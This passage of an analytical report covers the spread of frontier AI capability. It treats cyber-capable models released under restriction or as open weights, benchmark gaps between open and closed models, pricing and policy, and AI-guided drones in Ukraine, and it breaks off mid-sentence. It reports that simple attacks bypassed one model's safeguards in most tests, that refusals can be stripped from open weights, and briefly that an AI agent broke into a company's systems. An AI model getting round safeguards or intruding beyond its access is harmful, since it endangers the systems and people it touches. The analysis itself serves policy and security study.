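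The head start ended when attackers could get a similar model without effective safeguards. If GLM-5.3 was that model, the first partners had 143 days, from 7 April to about 28 August. Suppose it takes 90 days to repair a flaw and get the update to most users (90 days is also a common industry deadline for making a reported flaw public). The partners then had to find a flaw by 30 May to fix it in time. Many of the first 10,000 flaws would have been found by then. But the roughly 150 organisations that Anthropic added to the programme on 2 June had only 87 days, so at that pace they couldn't have got a single repair to most users in time.

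Hospitals, small companies and most others with software to protect never got access. For them, an open-weight model can be useful as well as dangerous. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, said it had used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when an OpenAI agent broke into its systems in July. Z.ai also published a list of 2,436 flaws that GLM-5.3 had found.

Z.ai also gave defenders some time. It delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners evaluated the model during the delay, and contrasts this temporary measure with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models. Two weeks is little time to fix flaws, and the developer can't withdraw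 the weights once people have downloaded them.

### Safety, sales and national advantage

Preventing misuse still matters after defenders have repaired everything they can, so it is a separate aim from giving them time. It is also harder to check, because nobody can count the attacks that didn't happen. The best evidence comes from attempts to get around the safeguards. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques worked against GLM-5.3 in 64 to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with safeguards. The comparison supports restricted access, but Anthropic was testing its own product against a competitor's, and determined attackers would try more than simple techniques. A developer that keeps its model closed can at least watch how people use it and ban those who misuse it.

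Withholding a model can also help a company commercially, by keeping rivals from copying it and by drawing attention to its abilities. Anthropic charged partners $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview once they had used up their free credits. In November, Mythos 5.2 cost $40. A company might charge a high price and limit its customers because it had too few chips to serve everyone, or because it wanted its product to seem exclusive. Anthropic also gave up two months of sales to the general public and offered its partners up to $100 million in free use. These facts fit a concern for safety and a commercial strategy equally well, so we can't tell from them which mattered more.

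The restriction gave Anthropic very little technical lead over OpenAI. GPT-5.5 matched the first Mythos result on "The Last Ones" within weeks, and the public could buy GPT-5.5 while Mythos remained unavailable.

The US government made the clearest attempt to secure a national advantage when the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic, by contrast, had been widening access abroad. Its June expansion of Glasswing covered organisations in more than fifteen countries, and the company had let a British government institute test the model.

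The order lasted 18 days, which was too short to change a lag of several months, and it did not stop Chinese developers from improving their own models. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 six weeks after the order ended. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai used the same base model as for GLM-5.2 and improved it with further training on longer and more varied tasks. If their report is complete, Z.ai did not need access to Mythos. Longer restrictions could still slow a developer that relies on distillation, but only if they also blocked its fake accounts.

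### Does the announcement itself help rivals?

A critic could argue that Anthropic gave away the most valuable information when it announced Mythos. Competitors learned that a general-purpose model could build complete exploits, and this may have spurred them on, as President Truman's announcement of a hydrogen bomb spurred on the Soviet leadership.

The Chinese reaction fits this argument. According to Baptista and Chen, the makers of 360's system and GLM-5.3 both positioned their products as answers to Mythos. Z.ai also compared its model with Mythos 5 on public benchmarks, so the published results gave it a target. The timing is plausible too, because four months is enough for further training on an existing base model.

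But it is hard to say how much of this Anthropic caused. Models everywhere were getting better at writing and repairing software, and Anthropic attributes Mythos's hacking skill to its general skill with software. Any company working on programming would probably have noticed the same side effect. OpenAI had nearly reached this level before the announcement, and about two weeks after it, GPT-5.5 would have shown Chinese developers what was possible. On that reckoning, if Anthropic had said nothing at all, it would have delayed them by about two weeks.

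If Anthropic had told no one about Mythos, it would also have left governments and the public unaware of the danger until another company released a similar model or an attacker used one. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, governments wanted independent tests of Anthropic's claims. AISI could provide them because it had run the same tests on AI models since 2023 and could compare Mythos with earlier systems. It then told British organisations to install updates promptly, control access and keep better records of activity on their networks. A company that keeps a model entirely for its own research can avoid this scrutiny.

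Anthropic could have taken a middle course and told only governments and the software companies that had to fix the flaws. That would have kept the details from the public, but the secret would probably still have got out. Around 50 organisations were using the model and finding thousands of serious flaws. Competitors would have noticed the unusual number of security updates, and Google, as a partner, would have known the reason.

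## Kimi K3 and the open-weight followers

While Anthropic and OpenAI were restricting their strongest models, the Beijing company Moonshot gave its best one away. It began selling access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, almost three times as many as Moonshot's K2 models, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). On the firm's index it came third, behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as the blogger scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

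Commentators disagreed about how far behind K3 still was. Fedasiuk wrote that the Chinese lag had shrunk to "something approaching a matter of weeks", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that the lag was six months and thought it was at least four. He also pointed to an unofficial early estimate that put K3's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models.

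McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that Moonshot claimed K3 was comparable to the best American models. The company's own results were more modest, with K3 beating GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 published tests but Fable 5 on only 12, by scaling01's count. Moonshot chose the tests, so a neutral selection might have been less favourable to K3.

### The American and British assessment

A week after K3's release, CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of its hacking ability. ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser and gives credit for each stage of an exploit, from crashing the program to running the attacker's own code. K3 scored 32.2%. The top American models averaged 76.2%, as Shen reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, had scored 24%.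 According to CAISI, K3 did not get as far as running the attacker's code on any of the 41 flaws.

On "The Last Ones", the simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 steps on average. GLM-5.2 had completed 11, and the best American models 28.5.

CAISI doesn't convert these results into months. McGuire put the lag at about six months. The network test allows a rough check, although a difference of one step out of 32 changes the estimate by about two months. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early February, completed 16 steps on average. If K3 was level with it, K3 was a little over five months behind. If K3 was really one step better than Opus 4.6, the first model known to have surpassed K3 was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, and the lag was just over three months.

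The evidence is thinner than for other models. The two institutes could run only some of their tests on K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it, and its overall hacking score comes from ExploitBench alone. Their joint assessment also did not cover programming or office work, where K3 may have been closer to the leaders. In a comparison of AI models by a Nikkei publication and the American company Weights & Biases, K3 came sixth overall, ahead of Google's and xAI's models, according to 聯合新聞網's *日、美合作AI實力調查 中國Kimi K3排名第6*. But it came only 70th at screening out inappropriate content, and in the joint assessment its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

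### Three measures of the open-closed gap

Three well-known measures differ on whether open-weight models as a group are catching up with closed ones. Epoch AI and Stanford HAI found that the gap had grown, while AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that it had shrunk.

| Source | What it measures | Earlier gap | Later gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Time lag in general capability | About 3 months (to October 2025) | 4 months (from January 2026) |
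| AISI | Time lag in hacking | 6–10 months (January to September 2025) | 4–7 months (mid-2026) |
| Stanford HAI | Gap in Arena ratings | 0.5% (August 2024) | 3.3% (March 2026) |

Epoch AI's estimate of the lag rose from three months to four, too small an increase to establish a trend. Its stricter rule for catching up gives a lag of six months for the later period. The average gap of 8 points on Epoch's index also suggests a longer lag. Epoch says this is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

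AISI matched each open model with an earlier closed model that performed about as well, and counted the months between their releases. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, from beginner tasks to ones that need over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months after Opus 4.5, performed about as well as it did. On "The Last Ones", a simulated network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives this comparison less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

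The time lag between open and closed models can shrink while the gap in their scores grows. AISI compared open models with closed models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded. Open models could be catching up with those earlier closed models faster than before while falling further behind the newest ones. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the April jumps.

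Stanford HAI's percentages have the same flaw as its figure for the American lead over China, because the zero of the Arena scale is arbitrary. In points, the best closed model led the best open one by about 7 (0.5%) in August 2024 and about 48 (3.3%) in March 2026. It could therefore expect to win about 51% of the votes between the two at the first date and about 57% at the second. The gap did widen, but the starting date was favorable to the open models, because Meta had published Llama 3.1 405B, one of the strongest open models of its time, only a month before.

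The Arena gap between the leader and the best open-weight model has probably shrunk again since March. In the week to 22 November, the leader had 1,527 points and Kimi K3, the highest-rated Chinese model, had 1,488, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). If no other open-weight model was ahead of K3, the gap was 39 points, or 2.6% by Stanford HAI's method.

Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, estimated in September that open models trailed closed ones by 4.4 months in the length of task they could complete. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla calculated that this length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but if the length for closed models doubled every 4 months instead, catching up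 would take about 14 years. The estimate is too sensitive to the doubling times to be of much use for forecasting. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy.

### A new set of tests quadrupled the gap

Moonshot released a stronger version of K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October. It scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, up from K3's 44 (Franzen, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026). That was 3 points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. In April, the best open models were 6 points behind on an earlier version of the index (Artificial Analysis, *Recent open weights model launches*, 2026).

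Four days later Artificial Analysis replaced several of its tests. Questions that were private or had hidden answers now made up 60% of the index, so developers could no longer tune their models to most of it. Opus 5.5 still scored 58, but K3.1 Pro fell to 46, which widened the gap from 3 points to 12 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, the best models whose weights were already public, scored 32, below Claude Haiku 5.5 at 36 (杨, 2026, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*).

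It is tempting to conclude that open models had been tuned to the public tests and that private ones exposed it. Epoch AI suspects the same problem. But Artificial Analysis also changed what it tests. Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks, now counts for 15% of the index, and HLE-Diamond, a collection of very hard academic questions, for 10%. Moonshot's own figures, which IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reprints, put K3.1 Pro 25 points behind Opus 5.5 on the first and 21.5 points behind on the second. If Artificial Analysis got similar results, these two tests account for

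0.15 × 25.2 + 0.10 × 21.5 ≈ 6 points

That is half of the new gap, so at least part of the widening may reflect a weakness in science and academic knowledge that Moonshot had openly reported.

How far open models are behind depends on the task. In November, K3.1 Pro's rating in the Arena's overall ranking was 1,482, 6 points below K3's, although its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long programming tasks, had risen from 13% to 67%. In the Arena's separate ranking for front-end development, which means building the visible part of websites and apps, it was 24 points ahead of K3, according to IT之家.

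### Prices and use

Customers may accept a model that is several months behind if it is much cheaper. Artificial Analysis calculates how much each model costs per task in its tests. An article from *The Economist* in Hindustan Times gives the July averages as $0.04 for DeepSeek's best model, $0.95 for Kimi K3 and $2.75 for Claude Fable. K3 therefore cost about a third as much per task as Fable, but about 24 times as much as DeepSeek's model. It was only slightly cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol, which Artificial Analysis puts at $1.04.

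Moonshot raised its price for a million output tokens from $4 for K2.6 to $15 for K3. Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI* says K3 also uses far more tokens than American models. A low price per token saves less if the model needs more tokens for the same job.

In AISI's own tests, one attempt at "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with either of Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

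Low prices have attracted many users. In May 2026 customers of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, used about as many tokens with the top Chinese developers' models as with the top American ones. In June use of the American models rose by two-thirds and use of the Chinese ones tripled, according to *The Economist*. This raised the Chinese developers' share of the two groups' total from about 50% to 64%. The American government's order made Claude Fable 5 unavailable for much of June, which led many companies to try alternatives.

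In August, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter were open-weight, and seven of those were Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware. But if closed models cost ten times as much per token, open models with 64% of the tokens earn only 15% of the revenue. The Linux Foundation found that closed developers took 96% of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Most OpenRouter customers are software developers who compare models, so they probably switch more readily than other users.

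### Why a company gives its model away

Moonshot spent a great deal of money training K3, and publishing the weights lets competitors sell it. A company needs good reasons to allow this, because competitors can charge less than it does. In July, DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for its V4 Flash model, while the cheapest outside provider charged $0.18 for the same model.

One is that Moonshot can't serve everybody itself. Kimi K2 ran slowly because the company lacked chips, and Mowshowitz found access to K3 unreliable in its first days. When other companies host the model, Moonshot loses some customers it might not have been able to serve anyway. It can also earn money from the largest hosts. Under K3.1 Pro's licence, a company that sells access to the model and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign an agreement with Moonshot, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica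 los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

Open weights also attract outside engineers. Huawei built on its earlier work with K3 to have K3.1 Pro running on its own AI chips the day Moonshot published the weights, according to IT之家's *华为宣布昇腾 0 Day 支持 Kimi K3.1 Pro 推理部署，2.8 万亿级 MoE 模型能力再进阶* (2026). Moonshot has an interest in this because American export controls limit its supply of Nvidia chips.

Releasing an open model can also help a less familiar company win trust. Customers can test the model, adapt it and run it without sending their data to China, and they can keep using it if the developer raises its prices or closes down. Products that use K3.1 Pro must display its name if they have more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, so popular products advertise the model. The attention may also help Moonshot with investors. Mowshowitz cites a Bloomberg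 report that after K3's success Moonshot told its investors it planned to list its shares in Hong Kong within six months.

Open-weight releases can also hurt richer rivals by pushing down prices for models below the frontier. Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.1 and $40 for Fable 5.2, which came out after K3.1 Pro. Competition from open-weight models may explain the cut, but so may competition from Google and OpenAI or a fall in Anthropic's own costs.

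Government policy probably encourages Chinese companies to publish. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 promised support for open-source AI. The effect of this encouragement is hard to separate from that of the companies' commercial motives, which would exist without it.

### What followers gain from published weights

If a company rediscovers a competitor's method and keeps it secret, both companies stay ahead of everyone else. But once Moonshot publishes a model, anyone with enough chips can run it, so a closed developer's secrets protect only the abilities that the best open model lacks. If open models trail by six months, an ability stays exclusive for about six months, even if no closed competitor copies it.

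A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back. AISI points out that the developer also permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or fix weak safeguards, and that users can often easily remove the model's trained refusals.

Weaker developers can also use the weights as a starting point. K3.1 Pro shows how much they could gain, because Moonshot made it by training K3 further and replacing some of its internal layers. It came three months after K3 and was far better at work that takes many steps, but only slightly better where a model mainly needs knowledge. It scored 52% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, compared with 47% for K3. A company that downloaded K3 in July could have attempted the same without paying to train a base model, though it would still have needed many chips and Moonshot's skill in reinforcement learning. K3's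 terms also allow other developers to distil it into smaller models, according to 聯合新聞網.

Published weights don't reveal how the developer made them. Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases, and none included enough information about the training data to meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. A follower can therefore run and adapt K3 but can't easily reproduce it.

Few people can run K3. The model file is about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's listed setup for serving it uses at least 64 AI chips. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leader, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. For a hospital or a small company with its own machines, the lag is much longer than the usual estimates of four to seven months.

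Moonshot tried to make K3.1 Pro less dangerous before publishing it by removing hacking material from the training data, according to Metro Libre. Moonshot said this lowered the model's score on an internal test from 90.5% to 81%. Even so, K3.1 Pro was much better at hacking than K3. Moonshot reports that it scored 74.7% on ExploitBench. Less than four months earlier, CAISI and AISI had measured 32.2% for K3 and 76.2% for the best American models. The comparison is approximate because the figures come from different testers. Franzen cites independent tests that also show improvement, including one on which the score rose from 58% to 95%. Removing the material may have slightly delayed the spread of the most dangerous skills, but others can train the model on such material themselves.

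### Will the best open developers keep publishing?

Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The same week, the French company Mistral published its Large 4 model, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

Two of the best-known open developers have become more selective about which models' weights they publish. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through the company's own service, although Alibaba has published the weights of many other Qwen models. Meta became known in AI for its open Llama models, but it withheld the weights of Muse Spark when it launched the model in April 2026. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch's index, within 3 points of the frontier.

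Meta's choice makes commercial sense. A company far behind the frontier gives up little by publishing its model, because few customers would pay a high price for it. As the company catches up, publishing would cost it more revenue and help more of its rivals. But this can't fully explain why Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max closed, since that model scored slightly lower than an open model Alibaba had already published. Alibaba runs a large cloud business and can serve its own models, so it needs outside hosts less than Moonshot does.

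Moonshot also sells access to a model before publishing its weights, for 11 days with K3 and 12 with K3.1 Pro. Shareholders might press a listed company to wait longer. Moonshot may also not keep control of that decision. According to *The Economist*, the Chinese government was considering whether to restrict downloads of Chinese models by foreigners.

If the leading open developers stopped publishing, the models already available would still work, but they would fall further behind every month, and closed developers' secrets would be worth more. Several developers would have to stop for this to happen, because any one that kept publishing would set the level of the open models available to everyone.

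### What governments could do

American policymakers disagree about whether Chinese open models are mainly a security risk or mainly a competitor. Lauryn Williams of the think tank CSIS emphasises the competition in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (2026). She warns that America has bet on leading through frontier models and could lose ground to cheaper open ones. If she is right, America could still have the best models while much of the world uses Chinese ones.

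*The Economist* reported in July that some members of the Trump administration wanted to put the Chinese developers on trade blacklists or warn American companies against using their models. McGuire said that nobody in Washington was pushing to ban open-weight models in general. He proposes denying Chinese developers the American chips they need to train their models and serve them worldwide. He accepts that open models carry a growing risk because users can remove their safeguards.

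In July, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Google, signed an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. They argued that restrictions would drive innovation abroad and leave the field to China. Anthropic didn't sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban. Some signatories have a commercial interest in open models, since Nvidia sells the chips they run on and Microsoft rents out computers to run them.

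Stronger American open models would give companies an alternative to Chinese ones without banning those. American developers have mostly published models well below their best. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open model that scores 140.8 on Epoch's index, and two days later it released GPT-5, which scores 150. Publishing stronger open models would help against Chinese competition, but it would also give every developer, including the Chinese ones, a better starting point. These models would carry the same risk of misuse as equally capable Chinese ones.

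Semafor calls enforcing a ban futile and would rather prepare for a world in which anyone can download powerful models without safeguards. That argument is convincing for small models, which a person can copy and run in private. It is less convincing for a model like K3, because few American cloud companies can run it at scale, and they are easy to identify. A ban could keep those companies from offering K3 to American businesses, but it couldn't stop a foreign government or a well-funded criminal group from running the model on its own computers. It would therefore do more to protect American developers' sales than to prevent attacks.

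## Drones in Ukraine: why a better model is not yet a military advantage

An army that downloads or steals a good model still has to turn it into something its soldiers can use. The war in Ukraine shows that this can take a long time. Russia and Ukraine both have skilled engineers and urgently need AI-guided weapons, but neither has produced a frontier model.

Drones are now the main weapon on both sides. Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said they account for over 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Most are small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. The pilot needs a radio link, which both armies try to jam by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies.

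### How last-stage guidance works

With last-stage guidance, a drone can finish its attack after the link breaks. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), which draws on dozens of interviews, describes a widely used Ukrainian system called VGI-9:

1. Before the flight, the operator enters a PIN code to activate the targeting function.
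2. The pilot flies the drone to the target area. If jamming disrupts the link on the way, a cruise control holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has left the jammed zone.
3. The pilot finds a target on the video and locks on to it.
4. The drone's own computer steers it into the target. If the link still works, the pilot can make small corrections.

In the last step, the computer measures how far the target has moved from the centre of the picture and turns the drone to centre it again, repeating this many times a second. It doesn't need to know what the target is. The Russian Molniya, a drone made of foam and plywood, follows a moving object that stands out from its background (Bondar, 2026, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*).

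The computer only has to steer the drone for a short time. Russian portable jammers protect valuable equipment within about 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS, and a drone flying at 100 km/h covers 300 metres in 11 seconds. Automatic steering also helps when there is no jamming, because pilots may see the video two to three seconds late. In that time, a truck driving at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres.

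### From a garage to mass use

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, watched a Ukrainian developer demonstrate this kind of guidance in 2024. The pilot locked on to a target and took his hands off the controls, and the drone flew into it. In a talk that September, *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, Scharre said that the system used no sophisticated machine learning and that its maker was "essentially a guy in his garage". He judged that the battlefield was several years behind the state of the art in AI. Even programs that recognise objects in pictures, which this drone didn't need, were over ten years old by then.

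Mass use of AI-guided drones came well after working demonstrations. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, according to CSIS, or about 0.5% of the roughly 2 million drones it was building a year. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates the first large-scale use of AI on short-range drones to 2025. AI-guided drones that strike supply routes far behind the front followed in spring 2026.

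Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that by September 2026 Ukrainian units were using more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision to strike targets. The ministry also reports that successful AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold since January. It doesn't give the January figure, so AI-guided strikes could still be a small share of all drone strikes.

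Russia may have gone further towards full autonomy. Ukrainian specialists who took apart a captured Russian drone called the V2U found a computer able to run AI software, but none of the parts an operator would need to control the drone. Bondar concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon in combat, and that it kept using the drone even though it killed or injured civilians. If she is right, a country that doesn't compete at the AI frontier was among the first to use such a weapon.

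### How often the drones hit

Most published hit rates come from people with a reason to exaggerate, or from people who could see only some of the attacks.

| Drone | Result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Small drone, manual control | 10–20% | Ukrainian interviewees |
| Small drone, last-stage guidance | 70–80% | Ukrainian interviewees |
| Hornet, a longer-range drone | Above 80% | A Russian Telegram channel |
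| Seven makers' drones on a test range | Six makers hit in at least two of three attempts | Ukraine's Ministry of Defence |

The first two rows come from CSIS. Several interviewees agreed on the figures, but the interviewees included companies that make the systems, and nobody had run a controlled trial. Highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50% without AI, so the improvement is smaller for them. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes: Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate* (2025) quotes a drone manufacturer who admitted that machine vision was developing more slowly than expected.

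The ministry's test of September 2026 is better evidence, because every company faced the same task. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot's help. If every drone had a 75% chance of hitting, each company would have had an 84% chance of passing, and about six of the seven should have passed. If the chance of hitting were only 50%, six or more would have passed 6% of the time. The result therefore fits the high hit rates, at least on a test range. The ministry doesn't mention jamming, decoys or enemy fire in its account of the test.

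The guidance is worth buying even if the combat figures are much too high. Suppose an ordinary drone costs $500 and hits 15% of the time, so each hit costs about $3,300. One Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, sells a guidance module for $50 to $100. With a $100 module and a hit rate of 75%, each hit costs $800. At that price, the module saves money if it raises the hit rate above 18%.

### How quickly each side responded

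CSIS reports that an opponent can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, while encrypted software takes longer. CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024) had already argued that drones have not given either side a decisive advantage, partly because innovations pass quickly between the two.

It isn't clear which side had last-stage guidance first. Russia's Lancet drone had a reputation for it early in the war, but Western experts doubted how much of its flying was automatic. Bondar found that by April 2026 every mass-produced Molniya, another Russian drone, had basic AI guidance. If large-scale Ukrainian use began in 2025, Ukraine was ahead by at most a little over a year, and may not have been ahead at all.

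Russia also found a way around jamming that needed no AI. It built drones that trail a long optical fibre, which carries the video and the pilot's commands. ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* suggests that Russian developers did this so they wouldn't have to wait for machine vision to mature. Wire-guided weapons are decades old. The cable adds weight and limits range, but even a rival with no AI guidance could use it to get past the jammers.

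Both sides learn from captured equipment. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 investigation, reports that Russian volunteers took apart a downed Hornet and wrote a 100-page study of its components. They found that the Ukrainians had obtained Russian drone detectors and adapted their drones to the detectors' blind spots.

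### Horowitz: money and organisational change

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that how quickly a military innovation spreads depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. Aircraft carriers need a lot of both, and few navies have mastered them. An innovation that is cheap and fits existing routines should spread quickly.

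Last-stage guidance is a good example of the second kind. The module fits on drones that units already fly, and CSIS found that soldiers learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. Both armies adopted it, as Horowitz's theory would predict.

Organisation mattered more to who could produce the drones at scale. Volunteers designed the Molniya in garages, and the Russian state then paid for mass production. In September 2025 Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones and 400 Lancets, according to Bondar. The first Molniyas cost about $300 each, while a Lancet costs about $50,000. Kronshtadt, a Russian company dependent on state contracts, had been promising swarms of cooperating drones since 2021. Bondar found no evidence that any had reached the battlefield, and by August 2025 observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

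Ukraine's defence ministry has simplified its approval process for buying weapons and now puts 80% of resources into drones that battlefield data show to be effective and 20% into new technology, according to *FPV drones cover 25 km and hit target under EW* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian news site Censor.NET.

Companies from richer countries sometimes struggled. The American manufacturer Skydio designed its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when jamming was hardly a concern. The drone used fixed frequencies and did badly in Ukraine. Skydio's staff visited the country more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 while developing a better drone. Ukrainian soldiers complained about the HX-2, made by the German company Helsing. DW cites reports that many HX-2s crashed soon after take-off in 2025 tests, although Helsing disputes this.

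Still, Ukraine is an easy case for Horowitz's theory, because almost any theory would predict that two armies at war will quickly adopt a cheap device that makes their main weapon more accurate. Fully autonomous weapons would be a harder test, because they require an army to change who decides to fire. DevDroid, a Ukrainian company whose machine guns track people automatically, hasn't enabled automatic firing because the guns might shoot Ukrainian soldiers, according to the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* (2025).

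### Ding: spreading a technology through the economy

Jeffrey Ding, also a political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain more from spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or AI, through the whole economy than from inventing it first. To spread it, a country needs many engineers who can adapt it to ordinary uses, as well as a few brilliant researchers.

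Much of the military AI in this war began in civilian companies. Respeecher, a Ukrainian start-up that made artificial voices for Hollywood, helped develop software that recognises drones and missiles by their sound. Skydio first built its tracking software to film athletes. The Russian manufacturer ZALA Aero seems to use the same AI in its military drones as in its drones that inspect energy infrastructure.

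Russia has also avoided the cost of developing frontier models by building government and military applications on open-weight models, including Meta's Llama, France's Mistral, and China's Qwen and DeepSeek. American companies supplied more than half of the AI-related components that investigators identified in captured Russian drones. Russia used this technology, much of it invented in the United States, against Ukraine while the United States was arming Ukraine.

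These examples support Ding's view that using a technology matters more than inventing it. They don't show that spreading AI through the economy gave either side an advantage, since both did it. His theory also describes how economic power shifts over decades, and a war can end before such a shift has much effect.

### Gilli and Gilli: the limits of copying

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that modern weapons have become too complex for a rival to reproduce even with stolen plans, which is a reason to expect leads to last. Germany soon built battleships to match Britain's before the First World War, but China had much more trouble matching the American F-22 fighter, although it could draw on cyber-espionage. Much of the necessary knowledge is in the experience of the engineers and companies that build such aircraft.

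Small drones are much easier to copy than the F-22. One developer in a garage could make a guidance system, and the hardware takes weeks to copy. But some of what the drones depend on is harder to reproduce. Neither Russia nor Ukraine makes the advanced processors its drones use. Ukraine's long-range attacks, which can follow routes of more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences, also depend on intelligence that allies help to supply. Capturing a drone doesn't give Russia the people and satellites needed to plan such a route.

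Building a frontier model, like building a fighter jet, takes experience that is hard to steal. But someone who steals a model's weights can run it without that experience, so Gilli and Gilli's argument applies much more to building the next model than to copying the current one.

### What use exposes

How well an army can keep its AI secret differs from one part of the system to another.

The general model is often public already. Ukrainian developers retrained publicly available models on their own combat data, according to Breaking Defense (2025). An army could use a secret model instead, but a small drone's computer can't run a large one. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) cites a Kyiv Independent investigation which found that hardware, rather than software, kept fully autonomous drones out of reach. A frontier model would have to run in a data centre,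 where it is easier to protect but needs a connection to the front.

**Battlefield data** are easier to guard. Ukraine's defence ministry has built a large collection of labelled images of military equipment. Approved companies can train their models on parts of it inside the ministry's computer system, without taking the images away. An enemy who captures a drone gets at most the trained model, not the footage used to train it. But Russia films the same front line, and old footage loses value as armies change their camouflage and decoys.

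**The software on a drone** goes to whoever captures the drone. Encryption can delay an enemy trying to read it, and VGI-9's PIN code stops anyone without the code from using a captured drone's targeting function. Neither hides which processor and cameras the drone uses. The Russian study of the Hornet identified its processors as Qualcomm's, and a Russian blogger reported that the Hornet's control signal was hidden in civilian Wi-Fi traffic.

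Integration with other weapons is hard to copy even when the enemy knows about it. Ukraine's Delta system combines drone video, sound recordings and intercepted messages on a digital map that soldiers can open on a phone or tablet. The BBC reports that AI analyses more than 50,000 video streams from the front every month. A rival that stole Delta's software would still have to connect its own sensors, units and commanders.

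**Tactics** can stay secret only until the first attack. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 100 drones in Operation Spider Web. The surprise attack succeeded, and many Ukrainians now fear that Russia will copy it. Units also give away information by publishing videos of their successful strikes. France 24 located 13 strikes from such videos and found that nine were more than 80 kilometres behind the front. Russia could use the same videos to estimate how far behind the front its supply trucks were at risk.

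### What a few months' lead is worth

An army benefits from a model only after adopting it. If a country gets a model *L* months before its rival, and the two need *A* and *B* months to put it to use, then

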